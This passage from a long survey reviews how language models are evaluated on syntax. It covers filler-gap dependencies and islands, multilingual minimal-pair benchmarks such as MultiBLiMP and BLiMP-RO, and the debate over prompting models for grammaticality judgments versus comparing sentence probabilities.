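| The same type with a relative clause in between | 20% | 14% | 17% | 56% | 75% |
| Average of the four | 51% | 63% | 59% | 76% | 85% |

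The models did well when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed and badly when it contained a gap it should not have. Warstadt and colleagues based their warning about good scores on these pairs, because a model that had learned how "who" and its gap go together would pass both kinds.

The pattern probably comes from a preference for "that", which is much more common than "who" after verbs like "learn". A model that always preferred "that" would get 100% on the first two paradigms and 0% on the last two, averaging 50%. The 5-gram model comes very close to this average. The LSTM's 63% is the average of two near-perfect scores and two below chance, so it does not necessarily reflect modest knowledge of filler-gap dependencies.

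The licensing interaction removes this preference. BLiMP's first kind of pair compares versions A and B, and its second kind compares D and C. Suppose "who" costs $c$ extra bits wherever it appears. Both B and D contain it, so the interaction becomes

$$(S_B + c - S_A) - (S_D + c - S_C)$$

and $c$ cancels. In a forced choice it does not cancel. If a gap without a filler adds 5 bits but "who" costs 6 bits more than "that", the model gets the pair wrong even though it has linked the two. This could explain how the same LSTM shows a healthy interaction and still scores 14% on some of these pairs.

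Forced choice has a further problem with islands. The bad sentence in a pair has a gap inside an island, but it may be improbable because the island construction is rare, because moving a phrase a long way lowers the probability of any sentence, or because it contains an unlikely sequence such as "cure and Gregory". The violation is the combination of the island and the gap, so a researcher has to vary the two separately to isolate it, as the garden-path suites do with "who was" and the ambiguous verb. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that such a factorial design is the best way to assess islands, and that BLiMP's pairs do not support strong conclusions about how models represent them. They did take the low scores as a sign that the models had learned the dependencies but not where they are blocked. The 2×2 results now make that interpretation doubtful for several islands.

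### Gaps that rescue other gaps

Others doubted that the networks had learned islands. Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli found in 2018 that networks gave low probability both to island violations and to yes-no questions of similar complexity, which contain no moved phrase. They attributed both results to complexity and word position. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy replied that whole-sentence probabilities are too coarse to distinguish a correct rule about islands from a mistaken one about yes-no questions. In *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2020), Chaves argued that the LSTMs had learned the dependencies and their islands very imperfectly, and had probably picked up surface regularities of the text. Those regularities would have to span more than a few words, since the 5-gram model learned neither the dependencies nor the islands.

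The most detailed challenge uses exceptions to islands. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is bad because the gap after "talking to" is inside the subject. Removing "you" creates a second gap and makes the sentence acceptable, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon". Linguists call the first gap parasitic because it depends on the second. Similarly, the coordinated sentence "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is bad, and removing "you" repairs it because "who" then links to a gap in both halves (across-the-board movement).

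Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested seven models on about 8,000 sets of parasitic gap sentences and 6,600 sets of across-the-board sentences. The models' training texts ranged from 8.6 million words of conversations with children to 400 billion words. In one item of the first test, a model had to give "soon" a higher probability than "you" after "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy". GPT-3 was right on 40.9% of the parasitic gap items and 71.6% of the across-the-board items. The other models scored at most 18.1% and 30.1%, respectively. Guessing would have scored 50%.

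This test has the same weakness as BLiMP's pairs. "You" is a common word after "annoy" and "soon" is not, so a model may favor "you" whatever it has learned about gaps. Lan and colleagues saw the problem and added a second test, in which the preference for "soon" only had to be stronger after "who" than after "that". With the letters used above, this requires

$$S_B - S_D > S_A - S_C$$

which is the same as requiring the licensing interaction to be positive. Scores rose for six of the seven models, but only GPT-3 and GPT-j, an open transformer with an even larger training text, did convincingly well. GPT-2 stayed below 80%.

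A transformer trained on Wikipedia got 14.4% on parasitic gaps in this second test. A score so far below 50% means the filler usually made the second gap less expected. Perhaps the network had learned the general rule that one filler goes with one gap, as the LSTMs of 2018 had, but not the exception for parasitic gaps. It would then have treated "who" as used up after "talking to".

### More text or better text

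GPT-3 and GPT-j did well enough that transformers can evidently learn a good deal about these exceptions. This doesn't help the case against innate knowledge, because their training texts correspond to about 10,000 and 36,000 years of listening, respectively, while the claim that Lan and colleagues dispute is about learning from eight years' worth.

They also asked whether the Wikipedia transformer failed because it was a poor learner or because its text was too poor. They added 200 sentences made from templates, such as "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon", to the 90 million words of Wikipedia and trained the network again. These were its scores:

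| | Parasitic gaps: "soon" against "you" | Parasitic gaps: positive interaction | Across the board: "soon" against "you" | Across the board: positive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 1.3% | 14.4% | 13.7% | 56.7% |
| With added sentences | 5.3% | 65.5% | 35.8% | 97.2% |

A few examples made a large difference to the interaction, so the network could do better but had lacked evidence. Lan and colleagues take this as tentative support for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

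However, the gains may overstate what the network learned about gaps. The added sentences are simpler than the test sentences, but they share the opening "I know who John" and endings like "soon". They also include grammatical sentences with "that" and a filled object. A network could improve by learning from them that "who" makes "soon" likely later on and that "that" makes "you" likely, without learning where the gaps are. Lan and colleagues concede that their second test cannot exclude this shortcut. The result also comes from a single training run.

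Another reply is that stronger models have learned the pattern. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 reached 100% on English parasitic gaps. On across-the-board movement, it matched the expected ratings for 83% of the English items but only 29% of the Norwegian ones. The 100% is hard to interpret because the paper lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" among the ungrammatical versions when describing the method, but correctly treats it as well formed when discussing the results.

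Models trained on less text may not learn even simple islands. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* describes a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed to learn wh-islands and adjunct islands. The LSTM trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia had passed on both, but Chang and colleagues used a stricter evaluation, which may explain the difference. How much text a model needs to learn islands depends on whether it only has to show a smaller interaction or has to prefer the right sentence every time.

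### One mechanism or many

The dispute about exceptions would be easier to settle if researchers knew whether a model has one general mechanism for linking fillers to gaps. Many constructions besides questions contain such a link. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of topicalization, where the object moves to the front for emphasis, as in "The author, the teacher liked". A model with one general mechanism could apply what it learned from common questions to rarer constructions, while a model with a separate pattern for each construction would need examples of them all.

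Behavioral tests have mostly suggested that models learn separate patterns for different filler-gap constructions, at least in the case of recurrent networks. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020), in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, used priming, which checks whether exposure to one construction makes another easier to predict. They found that the networks had a general representation of whether a sentence contains a filler-gap dependency, but no evidence that the constructions shared the grammatical limits they tested. Howitt and colleagues, in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024), retrained the smaller LSTM on text with extra examples of topicalization or of clefts ("It was the author that the teacher liked"). Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, summarize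 the finding as showing that LSTMs struggle to generalize to filler-gap constructions beyond those in their training text.

Experiments on the internals of transformers suggest the opposite. In 2025 Boguraev and colleagues reported structure shared across English filler-gap constructions, using a method that trains a small search procedure to find where a model stores a given distinction. Kumon and Yanaka object that such procedures can overfit to the words in their training examples. In their own comparison, results from the same kind of method varied considerably when the vocabulary changed. They also point out that the earlier study examined the running representation that passes from layer to layer, which could be similar in two constructions even if different parts of the model produced it.

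Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching, which needs no training. The procedure for one pair of sentences goes like this:

1. The model reads "The man knows who the teacher liked", after which a full stop is likely, and the researchers save the output of every component.
2. The model reads "The man knows that the teacher liked", after which an object such as "her" is likely.
3. During this second reading, the researchers replace the output of one component with the saved one and measure how far the prediction shifts from "her" towards the full stop.
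4. They repeat this for each component. A large shift means that the component carries information about the filler.

The researchers looked for the components that mattered in seven constructions, including embedded questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalization. In the version of Pythia with about a billion parameters, the same few attention heads in the middle layers, three in particular, mattered for all seven. These heads carry information about the filler to the position of the verb. A control task, recalling which country a capital belongs to, relied on different parts of the model. For the negative polarity item "any", by contrast, the components that mattered differed from one construction to another. When the researchers amplified the filler-gap components, the model's accuracy on acceptability benchmarks improved, so the heads affect its choices between sentences.

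The mechanism took longer to develop for rarer constructions. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common in English text as pseudo-clefts like "What the dancer is listening to is…". In Pythia, the representations for embedded questions influenced the prediction about as much at step 4,000 of 143,000 as at the end of training. Those for pseudo-clefts had still not reached their final influence at step 10,000. So the frequency of a construction still matters when it shares a mechanism with others, which fits the finding that models handle parasitic gaps only after an enormous amount of text.

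These experiments concern how a model links a filler to a gap. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) studies what stops it from doing so inside one kind of island, coordination. It treats the island as blocking a general filler-gap mechanism, with a strength that varies with the words. "What did she go to the shop and buy?" and "What did she read a book and buy?" both have a gap in only one of two joined verb phrases, but most English speakers accept the first and reject the second. A test that labeled every such gap ungrammatical would mark a model wrong for accepting the first, as speakers do.

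## Minimal pairs in other languages

Nearly all the results so far come from English. Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP in English because the linguists who wrote the templates were native speakers. They expected versions in other languages to cover more phenomena. English verbs have few forms, and English nouns do not change with their role in the sentence. A model can therefore do well on English tests without learning rules that speakers of Russian or Georgian apply in almost every sentence.

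### Translating, writing and editing

The quickest way to make minimal pairs in a new language is to translate English ones. Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) did this to create CLAMS, introduced in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*. They had linguistically trained speakers write grammars that produce equivalents of Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences in French, German, Hebrew and Russian.

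Much of the English set could not be carried over to the other four languages. None of them can drop the equivalent of "that" from a relative clause, as English does in "the author the farmers like". French and German use the same third-person reflexive for singular and plural, so they have no equivalent of the contrast between "himself" and "themselves". Negative polarity items work too differently across the five languages to compare. Only seven agreement constructions were left.

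Mueller and colleagues trained an LSTM for each language on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia, with five runs each. They also trained one LSTM on all five languages together.

| Construction | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 91% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 63% | 74% | 89% | 88% | 76% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 60% | 71% | 94% | 91% | 88% |
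| Across an object relative clause | 55% | 52% | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| Average of all seven | 77% | 83% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Average for the five-language LSTM | 74% | 78% | 81% | 81% | 76% |

English had the lowest average accuracy. Mueller and colleagues had predicted that richer inflection would help, because word endings give a network more evidence about sentence structure. Without German, the ranking by accuracy matches the ranking by inflection, but only four languages are left to compare. German did better than its inflection would predict, possibly because its articles show whether a noun is the subject or the object. The LSTM trained on all five languages did worse in every language than the LSTMs trained on one, despite seeing five times as much text, although its settings came from work on a single language and a larger network might have done better.

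Translated sentences make languages easy to compare but can only test grammar that English also has. Writing pairs by hand in each language removes that limit. Mandarin has almost no inflection, so agreement tests are of little use there. In *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021) wrote about 30 items for each of their suites, including some on classifiers, the words that Mandarin requires between a number and a noun. For example, the classifier for songs is correct before "song" but wrong before "album".

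Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches for Spanish in *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models*. They adapted 11 of the English SyntaxGym suites and wrote 15 new ones on topics such as adjective agreement and word order. They left out the garden path in "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" because the ambiguity does not exist in Spanish.

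Hand-written sets are small, so recent benchmarks often add machine-written sentences. BLiMP-NL, a Dutch benchmark (Suijkerbuijk and colleagues, 2025), has ten hand-written pairs per paradigm and 90 written by ChatGPT and checked by people. JBLiMP, a Japanese benchmark from 2023, takes its pairs from journal articles on syntax and leaves out those that most judges rejected. Even carefully made benchmarks need checking. Dutch speakers rated the sentences in 756 BLiMP-NL pairs one at a time on a seven-point scale. Tang and Qu found that the ratings did not support the label for 38 pairs, about the same share as in English BLiMP.

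The third method takes real sentences from a treebank, a collection of text with each word's grammatical role marked, and changes one word in each to make it ungrammatical. *RuBLiMP* (2024) has 45 sets of 1,000 Russian pairs edited from parsed text. The sentences are natural and the method scales well, but a model may have seen the original sentence in training and prefer it for that reason. RuBLiMP therefore keeps only pairs whose grammatical sentence shows no sign of having been in the tested models' training text.

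### How MultiBLiMP makes its pairs

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) automated the editing method in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, which has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. It covers only agreement between a subject and its verb or participle, in number, person or gender. The program draws on Universal Dependencies, a set of treebanks with a common style of annotation, and UniMorph, a database of word forms. It works in four steps:

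1. It finds sentences with a noun as the subject of a verb, and skips those with typing errors, foreign words or joined subjects such as "the boy and the girl".
2. It checks whether the language really requires the verb to match the subject in the feature concerned.
3. It looks up the verb and replaces it with a form that has a different value, so that "The boy walks" becomes "The boy walk".
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs of each type, choosing them so that rare verbs, long distances and distracting nouns are well represented. This cut the total from 1.4 million.

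The second step is the hardest to automate. "Oğlanlar yürüyorlar" is Turkish for "The boys are walking", with a plural ending on the verb. Removing that ending gives "Oğlanlar yürüyor", which is also correct and more common. A pair that treated the second sentence as ungrammatical would penalise a model that had learned Turkish well.

Jumelet and colleagues estimate from the treebanks how often the verb has the same value as its subject, separately for each word order:

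$$P(\text{verb is } x \mid \text{subject is } x,\ \text{word order})$$

If the language requires agreement, this should be close to 1. These are the figures for number in two languages:

| Subject | Dutch verbs that match | Turkish verbs that match |
|---|---|---|
| Plural, before the verb | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Plural, after the verb | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Singular, before the verb | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Singular, after the verb | 99.2% | 98.2% |

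About 84% of Turkish plural subjects that come before the verb take a singular verb. The program therefore makes Turkish pairs only with singular subjects, where a plural verb is an error.

A statistical test then compares each figure with 90%. The program discards a type of pair if the figure is clearly below 90%, and otherwise keeps it and labels the agreement as certain or uncertain. Agreement is often labelled uncertain in small treebanks. If agreement held only 90% of the time, 20 sentences would all agree with a probability of $0.9^{20} = 0.12$, which is above the test's threshold of 0.1. So 20 perfect examples are not enough, and the program uses an even stricter threshold because it runs many tests. For 14 of the 101 languages, no type of agreement was labelled certain.

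Some bad pairs can also get through because the program uses only word order. French participles, for example, agree with the subject after the auxiliary *être* but not after *avoir*, and Arabic verbs agree in number only with human subjects that come before them. The researchers checked samples of the pairs and made corrections for some languages on the advice of experts, but having speakers of 101 languages check everything would have been too expensive.

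### Model size and rare languages

Jumelet and colleagues compared whole-sentence probabilities in 42 models. The table gives results for some of them. "Rare" means the 60% of languages with the least text in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and "common" means the top 10%.

| Model | Rare | Middle | Common | English | All 101 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 77.2% | 90.3% | 96.2% | 99.4% | 86.9% |
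| Llama 3, 70 billion | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.2% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 74.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% | 99.5% | 82.7% |

OLMo 2 was best in English and worst overall, so a model's English score is a poor predictor of its scores in other languages. Larger models did better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was significantly ahead of the 8-billion one in 48 languages and behind in none, but its lead was no more than 10 points in any language.

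The amount of text in a language mattered a great deal. Jumelet and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a family of small models, each trained on at most one gigabyte of text in a single language. Goldfish models exist for 70 of the languages. They significantly beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama in 39 of these and lost to it in only seven. In 14 languages a Goldfish model beat every large model tested. Evidently, a small model trained only on one language can learn its grammar better than a large model for which that language is a tiny part of the training text. It isn't clear why, but the large models may have seen less or worse text in those languages, or the languages may interfere with one another, as they seemed to in the LSTM trained on all five CLAMS languages.

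Models were also more likely to choose the wrong verb when the tokenizer split the correct form into more pieces than the incorrect one. Languages with little training text tend to get few entries in a model's vocabulary, so their words are split more often.

### The loss after instruction training

Jumelet and colleagues found that post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, lowered agreement scores by about 3.3 points on average, after allowing for model size and family. Gemma 3's score fell from 90.2% to 85.8%, while the largest Llama model's fell only from 90.2% to 89.3%.

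In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested newer models on a slightly smaller version of the same benchmark. The drop in scores varied widely between model families. The largest Gemma 4 model they tested fell 9.5 points, from 85.6% to 76.1%, while the largest Qwen 3.5 model fell 1.1 points, from 83.5% to 82.4%. The table averages the scores of the largest model from each of the six families, and its last two columns are calculated from the scores.

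| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Before | After | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that languages with little text lose the most accuracy. This is true when the loss is measured as a share of the model's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. In percentage points, the rarest languages lose the least, but they also start closer to 50%.

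Some of the loss may come from the test setup, because the researchers gave base models the bare sentences but put the sentences in a chat format for the post-trained models. Two checks suggest that the format is not the main cause. Jumelet and colleagues had tried several chat formats with Gemma 3 and saw no improvement. Chen and Jumelet also put a short statement before each sentence, in the same language, naming that language. This raised scores by about two points both before and after post-training, so the gap stayed at about 3.4 points.

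### Georgian case endings

Georgian has a rule outside agreement that has no English equivalent. The ending of a noun depends on its role in the sentence and also on the tense of the verb:

| Georgian | Meaning | Ending on "father" | Ending on "house" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mama sakhls ashenebs | Father builds a house | Nominative | Dative |
| Mamam sakhli aashena | Father built a house | Ergative | Nominative |
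| Mamas sakhli aushenebia | Father has (evidently) built a house | Dative | Nominative |

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* has 370 tests. Most come directly from a treebank, and a native speaker helped to make some extra ergative forms. Each test gives the same noun in all three cases, and the model passes if it assigns the highest probability to the correct form. Five of the seven models predict a missing word from the words on both sides. The other two process text from left to right and must be scored on whole sentences, because a Georgian noun usually comes before the verb that determines its ending.

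The five fill-in models averaged 88.6% when the right answer was nominative, 48.8% when it was dative and 24.4% when it was ergative. The last figure is below the 33% expected from guessing. When the models failed on an ergative noun, they usually chose the nominative.

The study attributes this to frequency, since the treebank has 11,438 nominative nouns, 10,034 dative ones and only 475 ergative ones. Frequency fits the ergative result but not the dative one, because dative nouns are nearly as common as nominative ones and models still got only about half of them right. Something besides frequency also seems to make the models treat the nominative as a default.

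The left-to-right model mGPT-ka, which has 1.3 billion parameters and had extra training on Georgian, chose the ergative correctly 84% of the time, while the other six models scored between 14% and 26% on whole sentences. This suggests that a model can learn the rule, though the treebank sentences may have been in mGPT-ka's training text.

### Romanian beyond agreement

*BLiMP-RO* covers 50 Romanian phenomena in ten groups, so agreement can be compared directly with other parts of the grammar. Several of the phenomena don't exist in English, such as the word *pe* before certain direct objects. Linguists wrote 493 pairs, and 260 native speakers checked them, with at least 50 judging each pair. The speakers chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote another 6,000 pairs, and human checkers accepted 5,942 of them.

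| Model | Hand-written pairs | Machine-written pairs | Romanian part of MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoGPT2 (Romanian only) | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| RoBERT (Romanian only) | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| EuroLLM (multilingual) | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Salamandra (multilingual) | 82% | 90% | 94% |

The multilingual models score about as well as the Romanian ones on agreement, but they are 8 to 10 points behind on the hand-written pairs, despite being far larger (EuroLLM has 9 billion parameters and RoGPT2 has 124 million). A benchmark limited to agreement would have missed most of this gap. The gap is also less than half as large on the machine-written pairs, perhaps because a language model tends to write sentences that are easy for other language models.

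Binding, the rules for what words like "himself" can refer to, remained difficult. RoGPT2 scored 88.6% on it and RoBERT 86.2%, among their lowest results in any group. People scored 91.5%, which was also lower than on most groups. Small models trained on 10 million words of captions from children's videos scored only 59% or 60% on binding, compared with more than 81% on verb moods. The researchers also name extraction, the movement of phrases out of clauses, as a lasting difficulty. The two Romanian models averaged 91.9% and 95.4% on the larger group of word-order pairs that includes extraction, so the difficulty must be limited to some of those pairs.

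### Polarity items in 33 languages

*BLiMPPI* extends the treebank method to words like "ever" and "anymore". In 12 of its 33 languages, including English, German and Hindi, such words need a negative or similar context. The other 21 have a stricter rule, under which words like "nobody" generally need a negated verb. In Polish, for example, "Nobody came" is "Nikt nie przyszedł", literally "nobody not came".

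The program finds a polarity item in a treebank sentence, locates the word that permits it, and deletes or replaces that word. Deleting "nie" makes the Polish sentence ungrammatical. This method produced 12,866 pairs. In 17 languages, native speakers reviewed samples of up to 30 pairs each, chosen to include the ones that models got most clearly wrong. They objected in 9.6% of judgments overall, but in 30% for English and 20% for German. Words like "any" have more than one use in these languages, so removing the negation often leaves a grammatical sentence. The researchers corrected or removed the pairs speakers had objected to, and regenerated pairs where the problem was systematic.

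Twelve multilingual models averaged 92.0%, and the best, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, scored 97.9%. The average was 98.5% in English and 98.7% in Russian, but 83.1% in Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) and 77.7% in Icelandic. The models did about as well on the strict rule (92.1%) as on the English type (91.8%).

Models scored lower on polarity items than on agreement, but mainly when they were already weak in the language. Across 28 languages that are also in MultiBLiMP, six models averaged 89.7% on polarity items and 94.4% on agreement. Gemma 3 scored equally well on both, while OLMo 2 scored 11.3 points lower on polarity items. Polarity items are much rarer than agreeing verbs, so learning them probably takes more exposure to a language.

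### Easy in one language and hard in another

The Goldfish models suggest that polarity items are not much harder to learn in Icelandic than in English. When each language had one gigabyte of training text, they scored 91.5% in Icelandic and 92.9% in English, whereas the gap in the multilingual models was about 21 points. Most of that larger gap therefore reflects how much Icelandic text the multilingual models were trained on and how they learned it alongside other languages.

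The five LSTMs in CLAMS, one per language, were trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text, but the German one scored 81% on agreement across object relative clauses while the other four scored between 52% and 60%. German grammar may make this construction easier to learn, but we can't tell which feature is responsible when only one of five languages stands out.

Pairs may also be harder in one language than in another, even when the same program generated them. A 5-gram model got 89.5% of the Finnish polarity pairs right but only 34.1% of the Persian ones, so the Finnish pairs can often be solved from neighbouring words. The multilingual models scored 90.9% in Finnish and 94.8% in Persian, but the four-point difference understates how much more impressive the Persian result is. Sample sizes also vary, and the perfect scores that most models got in Indonesian come from only six pairs.

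A low score can reflect how a model splits words. Turkish marks negation with a suffix inside the verb. A Goldfish model trained on 100 megabytes of Turkish got 62.7% of the polarity pairs right, its lowest score in any language, and the researchers suspect that the model's word pieces obscure the suffix. With a gigabyte of text, the score rose to 93.2%.

High scores need the same caution, because a test may leave out the difficult parts of a language. For *M-GATE* (2026), professional linguists wrote sentences with errors in rules that the target language has and English doesn't, and kept the hardest. Most of the 53 models tested were close to chance at detecting the errors. These results can't be compared directly with MultiBLiMP's, because selecting the hardest items lowers scores and spotting an error is a different task from preferring one of two sentences. But they suggest that a model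 scoring 98% on agreement in a common language may not have mastered its grammar.

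## Asking a model for a judgment or reading its probabilities

Most of the results so far come from comparing the probabilities that a model gives to sentences. A researcher can also ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Linguists often ask people this kind of question, and the method works with any model that answers questions, including those whose makers keep the probabilities private. But the two methods can give very different results for the same model, and in 2023 and 2024 two groups of researchers disagreed in print about which result to believe.

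### Eighty sentences, each asked ten times

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested three OpenAI models between November 2022 and February 2023. These were ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. For every sentence, they asked the model, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

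The test used 80 sentences, five grammatical and five ungrammatical for each of eight phenomena. The phenomena included agreement with a distracting noun, polarity items, nested clauses, comparatives and the order of adjectives and adverbs. The researchers asked each model about each sentence ten times, which gave 800 answers per model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

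| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

All three models answered "yes" too often, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences overall. They rejected these more often than chance only for agreement with a distracting noun. On nested clauses, they were at chance even for the grammatical sentences, despite their tendency to answer "yes".

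The answers were also unstable. When asked about the same sentence ten times, a model gave its less frequent answer 1.84 times on average, out of a possible five. Counting only each model's more frequent answer didn't help, because it raised the share of "yes" answers to 85%.

Eighty native speakers answered the same question by pressing one of two keys. They did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones. Their answers were also more consistent than the models' and, unlike the models', became more accurate with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules and could not serve as models of the human capacity for language.

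The instability is weaker evidence than the bias. With default settings, these models choose each answer partly at random, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 will say "no" about twice in ten tries, close to the average in this experiment. People can also remember their earlier answers, and each participant saw the same ten sentences, all testing one phenomenon, ten times, usually in under ten minutes.

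### What a question tests besides grammar

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already warned against relying on such questions. To answer one, a model has to know what "grammatical" or "a good sentence of English" means, apply that idea to the sentence and report the result. It might fail at any of these steps even if it has learned the rule and treats good and bad sentences differently. Similarly, people can speak correctly without being able to explain the rules they follow.

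They compared the two methods on four tasks:

| Task | Reading probabilities | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | The probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | What word is most likely to come next? |
| Choose between two words | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of the two is more likely to come next? |
| Judge one sentence | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | Is this a good sentence of English? (once for each sentence) |
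| Choose between two sentences | The same comparison | Which is the better sentence, 1 or 2? |

The last two tasks used 345 items from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP, and each question came in three wordings. The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models, including davinci2 and davinci3.

Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best score. The answers and the probabilities also agreed less on individual items as the task moved away from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the rule.

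The single-sentence task favours the probability method because that method compares the two sentences of a pair, while the question requires a separate yes or no for each. Asking the model to choose between the two sentences is a fairer comparison. All the models that did better than chance scored higher on these questions than on single-sentence questions, though reading the probabilities still worked better.

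The result didn't fully carry over to Chinese. Given two Mandarin sentences, davinci3 chose correctly about 80% of the time when asked, but only about 60% of the time when its choice was read from the probabilities it assigned. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may score a Chinese sentence poorly when no other Chinese text comes before it.

### The same sentences as minimal pairs

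Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retested davinci2 and davinci3 on the sentences from Dentella and colleagues, this time using the models' probabilities. They paired each sentence with another to make a minimal pair.

Both models were at or near 100% on every phenomenon except nested clauses, where the people in the original study had also done worse than chance (47.1%). The probabilities also predicted people's answers to individual sentences. The less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

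Hu and colleagues also questioned the labels in Dentella and colleagues' study. Of the participants, 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the study labelled ungrammatical. Some people accepted every sentence in which "themselves" refers to one person, as many English speakers now do. These participants were probably judging correctly by the rules of their own English, whereas Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's wrong answers largely to tiredness and distraction.

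Finally, they asked four models the question exactly as people had seen it, including the instruction to answer with C for correct or N for not correct. In the original study, the models had answered freely and the researchers had sorted the answers. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people.

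### Whether the test should include a comparison

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this was a different test from the one people had taken, since a person can judge whether a sentence is grammatical without a second one for comparison. If probability shows whether a sentence is grammatical, they argued, some level of surprisal should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They found that the best possible cut-off in the new data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3.

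Two things had changed between the original study and the retest, the source of the judgment and the number of sentences compared. Setting out the results for davinci2 and davinci3 in this way makes it easier to see which change mattered:

| | One sentence at a time | Two sentences compared |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 59% and 56% | Not tested on these sentences |
| Reading probabilities | 60% and 58% | At or near 100%, except on nested clauses |

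The two methods give nearly the same result on single sentences, so most of the improvement seems to come from comparing two sentences. The 60% and 58% are slightly inflated, though, because Leivada and colleagues chose each cut-off to fit the data. The low accuracy on single sentences is unsurprising, since a sentence's probability also depends on its length and subject matter.

A model biased towards "yes" may also separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than its answers suggest. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for a grammatical sentence and 0.80 for its ungrammatical partner. It will normally answer "yes" to both and score 50%, but comparing the two probabilities correctly identifies the grammatical sentence.

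The best argument for single-sentence questions is that the dispute is about whether models have a human-like command of language, and people can give such judgments. Dentella and colleagues point out that linguists get reliable judgments even from speakers of dying languages who have little formal education. If a model's defenders can reject any test that works for people whenever the model fails it, the claim that its abilities are human-like can never be refuted. This argument is strongest against the 2024 paper's title and its conclusion about "human-like" generalization, which rest partly on comparing models' probabilities with people's judgments.

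But models can fail probability tests too, and often do, for example on many of BLiMP's island pairs. These tests can show what a model has learned, whether or not we think it resembles people. People also need to understand the question. Dentella and colleagues note that researchers often tell speakers to ignore official rules, and that a stickler might reject one of the study's grammatical sentences because it has "who" instead of "whom". Millière and Rathkopf call factors like the ability to interpret the question auxiliary factors.

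Each human participant also repeatedly saw grammatical and ungrammatical examples of the same construction, while each model got the eight phenomena mixed together. People's accuracy rose as they went along, so comparing the examples could well have helped them.

Leivada and colleagues also objected that less than half of the material in the retest came from the original study. That is a fair objection to calling it a re-evaluation, but adding a partner for every sentence made the low share nearly unavoidable. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer because it ended in C. This scoring mistake probably had little effect on the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, since the 2024 paper reports unusable replies only from davinci2 and davinci3.

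### Larger models answer better

The first studies in this dispute used models from 2022 and 2023. Newer results suggest that the better method depends on the model's size and training.

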